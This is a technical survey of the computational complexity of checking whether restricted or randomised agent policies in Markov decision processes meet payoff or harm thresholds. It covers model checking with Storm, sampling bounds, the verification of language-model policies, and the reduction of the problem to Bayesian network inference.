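# The computational complexity of checking that restricted or randomised agent policies meet payoff thresholds

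## Models, policies and the threshold question

In many planning and control problems, an agent acts step by step in an environment that responds partly by chance. Operations researchers, AI planners and engineers who verify safety-critical systems describe these problems with the same family of probabilistic models. They often ask threshold questions, which are yes-or-no questions that compare an expected payoff or a probability with a given number. Examples are whether the agent's average payoff reaches a required level and whether its probability of causing harm stays below a tolerated limit.

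Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to answer a question grows with the size of the input. For threshold questions, this growth depends on the model and on what the agent can see, remember and do. Restricting the agent can make the question easier or harder. If an agent has unlimited memory but only a partial view of its surroundings, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it can reach a given payoff. Capping the agent's memory makes the question decidable. If the agent sees everything, the question is easy to answer, but it becomes hard when the agent must ignore what it sees and choose its actions with the same probabilities at every step.

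### Models

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, a table of transition probabilities and a table of rewards. At each step the agent sees the current state s and picks an action a. It collects the reward R(s, a), and the environment draws the next state from the transition table's distribution for s and a. The transition table may omit some actions in some states, which is the simplest way to show that an action is barred. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines MDPs this way for Storm, a program that checks properties of probabilistic models.

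Later sections return to the following small MDP. Until its task ends, an agent stays in a single working state with two actions. The action "direct" ends the task at once, succeeding with probability 0.9 and causing harm with probability 0.1. The action "review" succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the agent in the working state, where it chooses again. Reviewing never causes harm, but an agent that always reviews needs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, steps on average, compared with one step for an agent that always acts directly.

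In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees an observation instead of the state, and several states may share the same observation. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) adds four components to the states, actions, transitions and rewards: a finite set Z of observations, a function that gives each state a distribution over Z, a distribution from which the environment draws the starting state, and a horizon H, the number of steps. An MDP is the special case in which every state has its own observation. After any history of actions and observations, the agent in a POMDP can compute its belief, meaning the probability of each state given that history. Beliefs can be treated as the states of a fully observable MDP, but much of the difficulty of POMDPs comes from there being infinitely many possible beliefs.

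The expected reward of an agent over H steps is the average of the total R(s₀, a₀) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}). When the process has no horizon, it is common to multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ below 1, so that the sum stays finite. The other quantity of interest is the probability that the process ever enters a bad state. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) also covers the combined aim of reaching a target while avoiding bad states. The probability of entering a bad state equals the expected total reward when the reward is 1 on the first entry into a bad state and 0 otherwise. Results about one kind of threshold therefore often carry over to the other.

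### Policies

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action based on what the agent has observed. A deterministic policy maps these observations to a single action, while a randomised policy maps them to a probability distribution over the set A of actions. Δ(A) is the set of all such distributions. Policies also differ in how much of the past they can use.

| Policy class | What the choice depends on | Form of a randomised policy |
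|---|---|---|
| Blind | nothing | one element of Δ(A), used at every step |
| Memoryless | the current observation | Z → Δ(A) |
| Finite-memory controller | the current observation and one of a fixed set Q of memory states | Q × Z → Δ(A), with a rule Q × Z × A → Δ(Q) that updates the memory |
| History-dependent | all observations and actions so far | histories → Δ(A) |

Each class contains the one above it, since a controller with a single memory state is a memoryless policy and a memoryless policy may ignore its observation. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) gives nearly the same list, with deterministic and randomised versions of every class except the history-dependent one, which it lists only as deterministic. With k actions there are only k deterministic blind policies, each of which repeats one action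 forever. There are k^|Z| deterministic memoryless policies, which is more than a million for two actions and twenty observations. Every randomised class, even the blind one, is a continuum.

Bovy and colleagues use "blind" differently from this report. In their blind MDPs, all states share one observation, so an agent learns nothing as it goes, but it can still count steps and play a planned sequence of different actions. A blind policy in this report can do neither.

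In the direct/review example the agent only ever chooses in one state, so blind and memoryless policies coincide, and one number describes each of them: the probability p of picking "direct". Let h be the probability that the agent eventually causes harm. Either it picks "direct" and causes harm at once, with probability 0.1p, or it picks "review", returns to the working state with probability 0.4, and faces the same h again. So h = 0.1p + 0.4(1 − p)h, and solving for h gives

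h = 0.1p / (0.6 + 0.4p).

An agent that tosses a fair coin before every step (p = 0.5) causes harm with probability 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625. If it instead tosses the coin once, at the start, and sticks to whichever action came up, the probability of harm is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Repeated tossing is riskier because it gives the agent another chance of picking "direct" after each inconclusive review. A policy that randomly picks a deterministic policy at the start and then follows it is called a mixed policy. Bovy and colleagues recall that, over a finite horizon and with unlimited memory, every mixed policy has an equivalent that randomises step by step. This equivalence fails under a memory limit, because the agent needs memory to store the result of its toss.

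Memory and randomness can also substitute for each other. A deterministic policy that reviews once and then acts directly if the task is still open needs two memory states. It causes harm with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and takes 1.4 steps on average. The blind policy with p = 2/7 achieves the same two figures without memory. If the thresholds were a harm probability of at most 0.05 and an average of at most 1.4 steps, both policies would meet them. No deterministic memoryless policy would, because always reviewing is too slow and always acting directly is too harmful.

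In a fully observable model, this effect arises only with two or more requirements, because some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal for a single discounted reward. Under partial observation, such policies may fall short even for a single objective. Badings and colleagues give a POMDP in which two states look identical to the agent, but one requires action a₂ and the other action a₁. A deterministic memoryless policy must choose the same action in both and gets stuck. An agent that picks either action with equal probability eventually reaches the target with probability 1, and so does an agent with some memory.

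### Three questions about one threshold

Given a set Π of policies, a probability of harm h(π) for each policy π, and a limit θ, it is easy to confuse three questions.

- Evaluation: for one given policy π, is h(π) ≤ θ?
- Existence: does Π contain some policy π with h(π) ≤ θ?
- Guarantee: is h(π) ≤ θ for every policy π in Π?

With θ = 0.05, the example gives a different answer depending on the set of policies.

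| Set of policies in the direct/review example | Does some policy keep h ≤ 0.05? | Do all policies keep h ≤ 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| only p = 0.5 | no (h = 0.0625) | no |
| every p from 0 to 1 | yes (p = 0 gives h = 0) | no (p = 1 gives h = 0.1) |
| every p from 0 to 0.375 | yes | yes |

The bound 0.375 comes from solving 0.1p ≤ 0.05(0.6 + 0.4p), which simplifies to 0.08p ≤ 0.03. Because h increases with p, checking the upper end of an interval is enough to show whether the guarantee holds throughout it. Larger models rarely have this property. When Π contains a single policy, all three questions are equivalent.

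A guarantee is the negation of an existence question. Every policy in Π keeps h(π) ≤ θ if and only if no policy in Π has h(π) > θ. Negation turns "at most" into "strictly more than", and whether the inequality is strict matters when h(π) equals θ. For example, p = 0.375 gives h = 0.05 exactly, which meets a limit of "at most 0.05" but breaks a limit of "less than 0.05". Similarly, every policy earns a payoff of at least θ if and only if none earns less than θ.

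One good policy is enough to show that such a policy exists, and anyone able to evaluate it can check the claim. A guarantee can also be refuted with one bad policy, such as p = 0.5 for the full range in the example, but proving a guarantee requires an argument that covers the whole set of policies. A permission that specifies which actions an agent may take, and when, defines such a set.

Probabilistic model checkers, which compute such quantities from a formal model, can answer all three questions for MDPs. Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a cooperative children's board game with about 22,500 states, in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. To evaluate a policy, the model checker Storm applies it in every state, which removes all choices and leaves a Markov chain, a process that moves between states by chance alone. The policy most likely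 to win the game picks all the cherries in time with probability about 0.773, while the highest probability that any policy achieves for the cherries alone is about 0.912. If the threshold for picking the cherries is 0.8, the answer to the evaluation question for the first policy is therefore no, but the answer to the existence question is yes. Storm also computes that the expected length of the game is between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds under every policy, which guarantees that no policy averages more than 23 rounds.

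### Complexity classes

A threshold turns the search for a best policy into a yes/no question, and complexity classes are collections of yes/no questions. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues point out in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the optimum is at least as hard as answering the threshold question, since anyone who knows the optimal value can compare it with the threshold. A proof that the threshold question is hard therefore shows that finding the optimum is hard too.

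P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The certificate is such an assignment. coNP contains the problems for which every no answer has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time.

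PP (probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of the possible random outcomes of a polynomial-time computation are accepting. One example is deciding whether most assignments satisfy a logical formula. A problem in NP^PP can be solved by guessing a short candidate and checking it with a PP oracle, an imagined subroutine that answers any PP question in one step. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk introduced the problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables satisfy it. This connects to policies because the first k variables represent the agent's decisions and the rest represent chance.

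PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. ∃R, also written ETR after the existential theory of the reals, is the class of problems that can be restated as asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Questions about randomised policies naturally take this form because the probabilities are real unknowns. In the example, the existence question is whether some real number p satisfies 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 and 0.1p ≤ 0.05(0.6 + 0.4p). Some systems, such as x·x = 2, have only irrational solutions, which cannot be written exactly as fractions. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, regard the lack of short certificates as a main reason to doubt that ∃R equals NP, though nobody has ruled out that the two are equal.

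Finally, a problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, whatever time and memory it may use.

Theorists compare problems using reductions, which efficiently convert each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. "NP-hard" is therefore a lower bound on difficulty, "in NP" is an upper bound, and "NP-complete" is both. These bounds describe the worst case, so many instances of a hard problem may still be easy.

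The known inclusions run from P through NP and coNP to PP, then to NP^PP, PSPACE and EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXP differ, but all the classes between them could in principle equal P, although few expect it. ∃ℝ lies between NP and PSPACE, and *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) still describes its exact position as wide open.

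An existence question belongs to NP if a suitable policy is short enough to write down and quick to evaluate. Either condition can fail. A history-dependent policy may be too long, since with two possible observations at each of 30 steps it must cover more than a billion observation sequences. Evaluating a policy may require a count over exponentially many chance outcomes, which leads to NP^PP. The policy's probabilities may also have no short exact description, which leads to ∃R.

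Guarantee questions have coNP in place of the NP used for existence questions, and ∀R, built on "for all real numbers", in place of ∃R. Littman and colleagues found this pattern in plans that leave the order of some steps open. In their toy domain, an agent digs a moat and tries to build a sand castle. One plan has three digging steps and two building steps, with at least two digs before any attempt to build. It permits two distinct sequences, which succeed with probabilities 0.65625 and 0.671875. With a threshold of 0.66, only the second passes. In models that list every state, deciding in general whether some permitted order passes is NP-complete, and deciding whether all of them pass is coNP-complete.

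For agents with unrestricted memory, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding optimal policies in MDPs is P-complete, so the problem is tractable but parallel computing probably can't speed it up greatly. They also showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete with partial observation and a finite horizon. With partial observation and no horizon, it is undecidable. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves this even for POMDPs with a single observation, by constructing such a POMDP from any program for a simple universal type of computer. If the program halts, repeating some sequence of actions often enough lifts the probability of success above a fixed threshold. If the program runs for ever, no policy does. An algorithm for the threshold question would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

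Madani, Hanks and Condon showed, as *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) recounts, that no algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target in a POMDP, even to within a fixed error of one third. An algorithm can, however, decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1. Getting a numerical answer for partially observing agents in general therefore requires some restriction, usually a limit on the agent's memory. But limiting memory can also make a problem harder. Vlassis and colleagues proved that finding the best randomised blind policy is NP-hard even in an MDP, where finding the best unrestricted policy takes only polynomial time.

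### The size of the input

All these results measure effort against the length of the input, so they depend on how the model is written down. An explicit model lists every state and, for each action, gives a table of probabilities with one row and one column per state. Bovy and colleagues follow the usual convention of storing each probability as a ratio of two binary integers. They write the horizon in unary, as a string of H marks, so a horizon of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 marks. In binary it would take only 10 digits, and an algorithm that steps through the horizon would look exponentially slower relative to the length of its input.

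A compact model describes states through variables. Thirty yes/no variables define more than a billion states, but the description may fit on a page if each variable depends on only a few others. Bayesian networks are one way to write such dependencies. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of states can therefore take time exponential in the length of the description. Littman and colleagues list the threshold question for fully observable planning with no limit on the plan as P-complete for explicit models and EXP-complete, hence provably intractable, for compact ones.

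The policy is also part of the algorithm's input or output. A table with one action for each of a billion states would cancel the space saved by a compact model, so Littman and colleagues consider only plans about as long as the model's description. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues classify their results by both policy type and model representation in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*.

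## Checking one given policy

Fixing a policy reduces the model to a Markov chain, so if the model is given explicitly, calculating the policy's payoff and comparing it with the threshold takes polynomial time.

### The induced Markov chain

Suppose a memoryless policy π picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s). The agent then moves from s to s′ with probability

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

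which averages the model's transition probabilities over the policy's choices. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, call the result the induced Markov chain. Rewards average in the same way. In the direct/review example with p = 0.5, the working state leads to success with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, to harm with probability 0.05 and back to itself with probability 0.2.

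Partial observation adds only one more average to the calculation. If state s produces observation z with probability O(z | s), then Σ_z O(z | s) π(a | z) replaces π(a | s). The person checking the policy has the whole model, so they can follow the true states without computing beliefs, even when the agent does not know which state it is in. The undecidability of planning in POMDPs therefore does not affect the evaluation of a memoryless policy.

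Let x_s be the probability of ever entering a bad state when the chain starts in s. Three rules determine these numbers.

1. If s is bad, x_s = 1.
2. If no path leads from s to a bad state, x_s = 0. A search through the graph of possible moves finds these states.
3. For every other state, x_s = Σ_{s′} P_π(s′ | s) · x_{s′}.

The third rule gives one linear equation per remaining state. The second rule ensures that the system has exactly one solution. Without it, a finished task that stays finished would contribute only the equation x = x, so there could be many solutions. Gaussian elimination solves n linear equations in roughly n³ arithmetic operations, and the intermediate fractions stay polynomially long. The last step compares x for the starting state with the threshold θ.

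Expected discounted payoffs satisfy a similar system, v_s = R_π(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P_π(s′ | s) · v_{s′}. With a finite horizon H, the payoffs can be computed by H rounds of substitution instead of by solving a system. In a compact model the same equations apply, but there may be exponentially many.

Model checkers automate these steps. Users usually state the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for describing how a random process behaves over time. For example, P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires that, with probability at least 0.99, a robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. To check this, the model checker gives goal states the value 1 and collision states the value 0, then solves the equations for the values of the remaining states.

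PRISM is a model checker and a widely used language for writing the models. A PRISM model consists of variables and commands, and each command has a condition, an action name and a list of probabilistic updates. The action "review" would need one command, which applies in the working state and ends the task with probability 0.6 or changes nothing with probability 0.4. Storm also reads this language and expands the commands into a transition table. It can shrink the table by merging states that behave alike. Volk and colleagues report that merging removes 95% of the states in their model of the orchard board game.

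### Controllers with memory

A finite-memory controller needs a larger chain, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a model state and a memory state. To get from (s, q) to (s′, q′), the model must move from s to s′ while the controller updates its memory from q to q′. If η(q′ | q, z, a) denotes the controller's memory rule, the probability is

Σ_z O(z | s) Σ_a π(a | q, z) · η(q′ | q, z, a) · P(s′ | s, a).

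Consider an agent that always reviews first. If the first review is inconclusive, it switches to a second memory state, in which it tosses a fair coin before every step to choose between "direct" and "review". Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of harm from the working state with the first and second memory state. Then

x₁ = 0.4x₂ and x₂ = 0.05 + 0.2x₂,

so x₂ = 0.0625 and x₁ = 0.025. The expected numbers of steps satisfy t₁ = 1 + 0.4t₂ and t₂ = 1 + 0.2t₂, which gives t₁ = 1.5.

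The chain has |S| · |Q| states, so evaluation still takes polynomial time if the input lists the memory states. That list can be long. For example, a controller that stores the last five observations needs 20⁵, or 3.2 million, memory states if there are twenty possible observations at each step. For a policy that depends on the entire history, Ohlmann and colleagues use the histories as the chain's states, and a process with no horizon can have infinitely many histories.

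### Rounding errors near the threshold

Elimination is slow for very large chains, so solvers often start from a guess and substitute it into the equations repeatedly until the values settle. Storm's default precision is 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosened this to 0.1, Storm calculated the best probability of winning the orchard game as 0.5815 instead of 0.6314. With a threshold of 0.6, that error would have changed the answer from yes to no. Their calculation also optimises over policies, but repeated substitution has the same weakness when the policy is fixed.

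Values that barely change from one round to the next can still be far from the solution. For example, if a state leads to harm with probability 10⁻⁷, to success with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise back to itself, the probability of eventual harm is one half. Starting from 0, the first substitution gives 10⁻⁷, and a solver that stops when a round changes the value by less than 10⁻⁶ would return that value. Safer methods compute a lower and an upper bound and return an answer only when both are on the same side of the threshold. If the true value equals the threshold, this may never happen, and only exact arithmetic with fractions settles the question.

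A simpler remedy is to leave a margin. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) lowers each required probability by 10⁻⁴ to allow for Storm's numerical error. But with this margin, a policy that fails once in 20,000 runs would pass a requirement of success with probability 1.

Errors in the model itself can matter far more. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each die face in the orchard game vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best probability of winning then ranges from 0.4315, under the die probabilities least favourable to the players, to 0.7961, under the most favourable.

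### Estimating by sampling

Simulation avoids the equations altogether. An evaluator runs the policy n times and records the fraction p̂ of runs that end in harm. If the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this fraction misses the true probability h by ε or more:

Pr(|p̂ − h| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 0.01 gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. The formula does not include the number of states, so this many runs is enough for a model of any size, provided that each run ends.

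Sampling is slow when high accuracy is needed because the number of runs grows with 1/ε², so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. In the direct/review example, the blind policy with p = 0.376 causes harm with probability of about 0.0501, just over the limit of 0.05. Distinguishing the two numbers requires about 162 million runs using Hoeffding's inequality. A sharper calculation, which uses the fact that rare outcomes vary less, still requires about 16 million. Solving the linear equation answers the question in one line. When h is exactly 0.05, no number of runs can show that the policy meets the limit.

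Rare harms take far more runs to check. Suppose the limit is one harmful run in a million. An estimate accurate to within 0.01 is too coarse to check this. If each run causes harm with probability h, all n runs are free of harm with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n exceeds about 3/h. Even 18,400 harmless runs would therefore be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a harm probability of about 1 in 6,000. Checking the limit at the same confidence requires about 3 million harmless runs, which would take more than five years at one minute each, one after another.

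### Language models as policies

Some policies exist only as programs that can be queried for an action, with no table of their choices. The tool COOL-MC connects such programs to Storm. It starts in the model's initial state, queries the policy for an action, adds the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. The resulting chain contains only states that the policy can reach. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to a neural network trained to schedule maintenance for a group of bridges and finds a 3.55% probability of bridge failure.

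*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extended this procedure to language models. The policy is π(s) = O(f(I(s))), where the encoder I turns the state s into a prompt describing the task and the current situation, the language model f produces a reply, and the parser O extracts an action from the reply. If the reply contains no valid action, the parser returns a default action or raises an error. The result therefore applies to the language model together with its prompt and parser, and changing any of them requires a new check.

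They tested five small open models on three tasks. In Taxi, the agent must not run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes, moving in the intended direction only about a third of the time. In Stock Market, it trades shares and must avoid bankruptcy. For comparison, they checked neural policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The table gives the probability of harm in each case.

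| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into water | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) | 0 | 0.98 | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n (E4B) | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

An agent can score zero in this table without being competent. Mistral's chain for Frozen Lake has only four states, but every route from the start to the goal crosses at least seven squares, so Mistral never reaches the goal. The chain's four states and ten transitions are what we would expect from an agent that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row. Adding a requirement on the probability of reaching the goal would have revealed this failure.

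Querying the language models took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for a 17-state Frozen Lake chain, whereas Gemma 3n took three seconds for one of the same size. The largest chain completed for a language model had 691 states.

The method also requires a memoryless policy. Each prompt describes only the current situation and leaves out the language model's earlier replies. An agent that keeps a running transcript has a history-dependent policy, which makes its chain larger. The Taxi prompt gives the position and fuel level but omits the passenger's location, which is also part of the current state. The method still works because the chain follows the full state.

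In a 2026 follow-up, Gross uses a small neural network as the policy instead of querying a language model in every state. A language model reads the PRISM model and writes the network's weights. Gross tests DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro in this role, both much larger than the language models in the earlier tests. COOL-MC then checks the network on PRISM models with up to 16,496 states. In all 18 runs on three tasks, the first network that the language model wrote achieved the best possible probability of success.

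The same experiments show that checking a policy's choices one state at a time is a poor substitute for analysing the chain. Two networks for a taxi task chose an optimal action in 39% of states, yet completed the task with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome. In another run, the taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger with less than four units of fuel. Correcting the network's individual choices raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. Checking the policy with Storm revealed the failure, and the language model fixed it in one further revision.

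### Policies that answer at random

Language models normally draw their replies at random. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply, making the model a deterministic policy. Their result need not hold once the seed varies. Suppose a language model in the direct/review example answers "direct" half the time. With a fixed seed, it always gives the same answer, and the check returns a harm probability of either 0 or 0.1. Without a fixed seed, the probability is 0.0625. Gross and colleagues note that replies from models running on cloud services may still vary even when the temperature, which controls the randomness of the replies, is set to zero.

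The induced-chain method works for randomised policies if their action probabilities are known. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) used Storm to check trained policies that choose actions at random. Gross and colleagues suggest using this earlier method for language models, but they ran theirs on Ollama, which did not give access to the probabilities.

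A language model's action probabilities are easy to extract when its reply is a single word from a short list. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) fixes the reply format so that the choice always appears in the same position, then reads the model's scores for the allowed words there and converts them into probabilities. Repeating this for every possible memory state gives a complete table, which is a randomised finite-memory controller. The study uses the table for simulations, but it could also supply the probabilities for a chain of state and memory pairs.

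Longer replies are harder to check because many different texts can lead to the same action. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat text generation as a Markov chain with one state for each partial text. To limit the chain's size, they keep only the most probable next tokens (words or parts of words) and send the remaining probability to a dead-end state. Even so, five tokens from Mistral-7B produced about 255,000 states, and encoding and checking the chain took more than 13 hours.

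At each step, that test kept only enough tokens to cover 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 15 tokens. After five steps, the texts it followed could account for as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of all replies, and for less wherever the 15-token limit applied. The calculated probability of 0.0365 for text leaning towards male terms is therefore only a lower bound, so it could show that the true probability exceeds 0.03 but not that it is below 0.05.

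*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a reply passes a fixed test. It repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply and tests each finished one. The lower bound is the total probability of the replies that have passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed. If the threshold lies between the two bounds, it remains open whether the policy meets it.

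They tested this on five open-weight models with 300 prompts per task, counting a prompt as risky if more than 10% of the probability fell on replies that failed the test. In the toxicity task, their program classified 280 prompts for Llama-3.3-70B, while a sampling method with the same budget classified 34. The sampling method adds up the exact probabilities of the different replies it draws, so repeated draws of the same reply add nothing. The program's advantage was smaller for insecure code, where it left 143 prompts unclassified for Qwen3-4B. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, and longer replies require more computation. The program also needs the language model's next-token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

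Such bounds could also be used for agents. If the fixed test is whether a reply leads to a particular action, the bounds give an interval for that action's probability in one state. Intervals for every reachable state would define a chain with uncertain transition probabilities, which Storm can analyse. Wadhwa and colleagues examine single replies and do not take this step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safety rules, found that none of the studies it included applied PRISM-style model checking to the plans of language-model agents, though some related work learns a probabilistic model from an agent's behaviour as it runs.

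## Compact models and the reduction to Bayesian networks

In a compact model, the equations for an induced Markov chain may be too numerous to write out. A Bayesian network describes the same randomness one variable at a time. Programs that calculate probabilities in such networks can sometimes find a policy's payoff without listing the states.

### From influence diagram to Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows pointing into it. Each variable has a table that gives its distribution for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete assignment is the product of one entry from each table:

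Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π_i Pr(v_i | values of the parents of V_i).

A Bayesian network with thirty yes/no variables, each with at most three parents, needs at most 30 × 2³ = 240 numbers. A single table of all their combinations would need more than a billion.

An influence diagram adds decision variables and utility variables to a Bayesian network. A decision variable has no probability table, and its parents are what the agent knows when it decides. A utility variable is a fixed function of its parents, and the agent's payoff is the sum of its utilities. A multi-agent influence diagram assigns each decision and utility to one of several agents. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) studies the computational complexity of these diagrams.

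A policy supplies the missing tables by giving each decision D a decision rule π_D, which specifies the probability of each action for each combination of the parents' values. Every variable then has a table, so the diagram becomes a Bayesian network. This network is the compact counterpart of the induced Markov chain. When there are several agents, fixing the policies of all agents but one turns their decisions into chance variables and leaves a single-agent problem.

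The expected utility of the policy is then

EU(π) = Σ_U Σ_u Pr_π(parents of U take the values u) · U(u).

The formula uses only the probabilities of the utilities' parents, not those of complete assignments. Calculating the probability that a few variables take given values is a standard task called marginal inference.

A one-step variant of the direct/review example has three variables. R is whether the task is risky, which has probability 0.2, A is the agent's action, and H is whether harm occurs. Acting directly causes harm with probability 0.3 on a risky task and 0.05 on a routine one, which averages to the 0.1 used earlier. Reviewing never causes harm. Harm costs 10 and a review costs 1. Arrows lead from R and A to H, and an arrow from R to A means that the agent knows whether the task is risky.

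Suppose the agent reviews risky tasks and acts directly on routine ones. Only three of the eight assignments then have positive probability:

- risky, review, no harm: 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2
- routine, direct, harm: 0.8 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.04
- routine, direct, no harm: 0.8 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.76

So Pr(harm) = 0.04, Pr(review) = 0.2, and the expected utility is −10 × 0.04 − 1 × 0.2 = −0.6. The same calculation works for the other deterministic rules.

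| Decision rule | Pr(harm) | Pr(review) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 0.10 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Always review | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Review if risky | 0.04 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Review if routine | 0.06 | 0.8 | −1.4 |

Deleting the arrow from R to A hides the risk from the agent. If the agent then acts directly with probability p, its expected utility is −10 × 0.1p − (1 − p) = −1 for every p. The arrow therefore raises the agent's expected utility by 0.4.

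A threshold on a sum of utilities can also become a threshold on one probability. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams*, replace each utility with a yes/no variable that is more likely to be "yes" the higher the utility, then add a variable O that in effect copies one of these, chosen at random. In the example the utilities range from −10 to 0, so a utility of u becomes a "yes" with probability (u + 10)/10. For the best rule in the table, these probabilities average 0.96 for the harm utility and 0.98 for the review utility, so Pr(O = yes) = 0.97. Undoing the scaling gives 2 × (−10 + 10 × 0.97) = −0.6, as before. The payoff is at least −0.7 exactly when Pr(O = yes) is at least 0.965.

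### Why inference is PP-complete

Deciding whether a marginal probability exceeds a threshold is PP-complete. The hardness proof is a reduction from majority satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a logical formula.

For the formula (x₁ or x₂) and x₃, the network has one variable for each of x₁, x₂ and x₃, each true with probability 1/2 and without parents. A fourth variable has x₁ and x₂ as parents, and its table reproduces "or" using only zeros and ones. A fifth does the same for "and", with the fourth variable and x₃ as parents. The fifth variable is true with probability 3/8, because three of the eight assignments satisfy the formula. Since 3/8 is below 1/2, the answer to the majority question is no. The construction works for every formula, and the network is about as long as the formula. No variable needs more than two parents, so the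 hardness does not come from large tables.

The problem also belongs to PP, because a program can draw each variable at random after its parents and accept if the target variable comes out true. It accepts with exactly the marginal probability, so comparing that probability with 1/2 is a PP question. Other thresholds require adjusting the program. For a threshold of 0.9, the adjusted program runs this sampling procedure with probability 5/9 and otherwise rejects, so it accepts with probability above 1/2 exactly when the marginal probability is above 0.9.

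This program is the simulation method of the previous section, which needs many runs when the probability is close to the threshold. With 100 variables, the satisfying assignments may outnumber the others by only two out of 2¹⁰⁰, so the method would need an astronomical number of runs.

### Treewidth

Many networks have a structure that makes exact inference fast. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → … → X₃₀ of yes/no variables, the distribution of each variable follows from that of the one before:

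Pr(X_{t+1} = x′) = Σ_x Pr(X_t = x) · Pr(X_{t+1} = x′ | X_t = x).

Each step takes four multiplications, so computing the last variable's distribution takes 116. Summing over complete assignments would instead involve more than a billion terms. The step-by-step method needs far fewer operations because the variables after X_t depend on those before it only through X_t.

Treewidth measures how far this idea extends to other graphs. A tree decomposition covers the network with overlapping groups of variables arranged in a tree. Each variable must appear in some group together with all of its parents, and the groups containing any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth of the network is the smallest width of any decomposition. The chain has treewidth 1, with groups {X₁, X₂}, {X₂, X₃} and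 so on. The network of R, A and H has treewidth 2, because H and its two parents must share a group.

Inference works through the groups one at a time and passes a table from each to the next. If variables have k values and the treewidth is w, a table has at most about k^(w+1) entries, so inference takes polynomial time when w is bounded by a constant. Mauá and colleagues cite an algorithm by Hans Bodlaender that, for any fixed width, finds a decomposition in linear time or shows that none exists.

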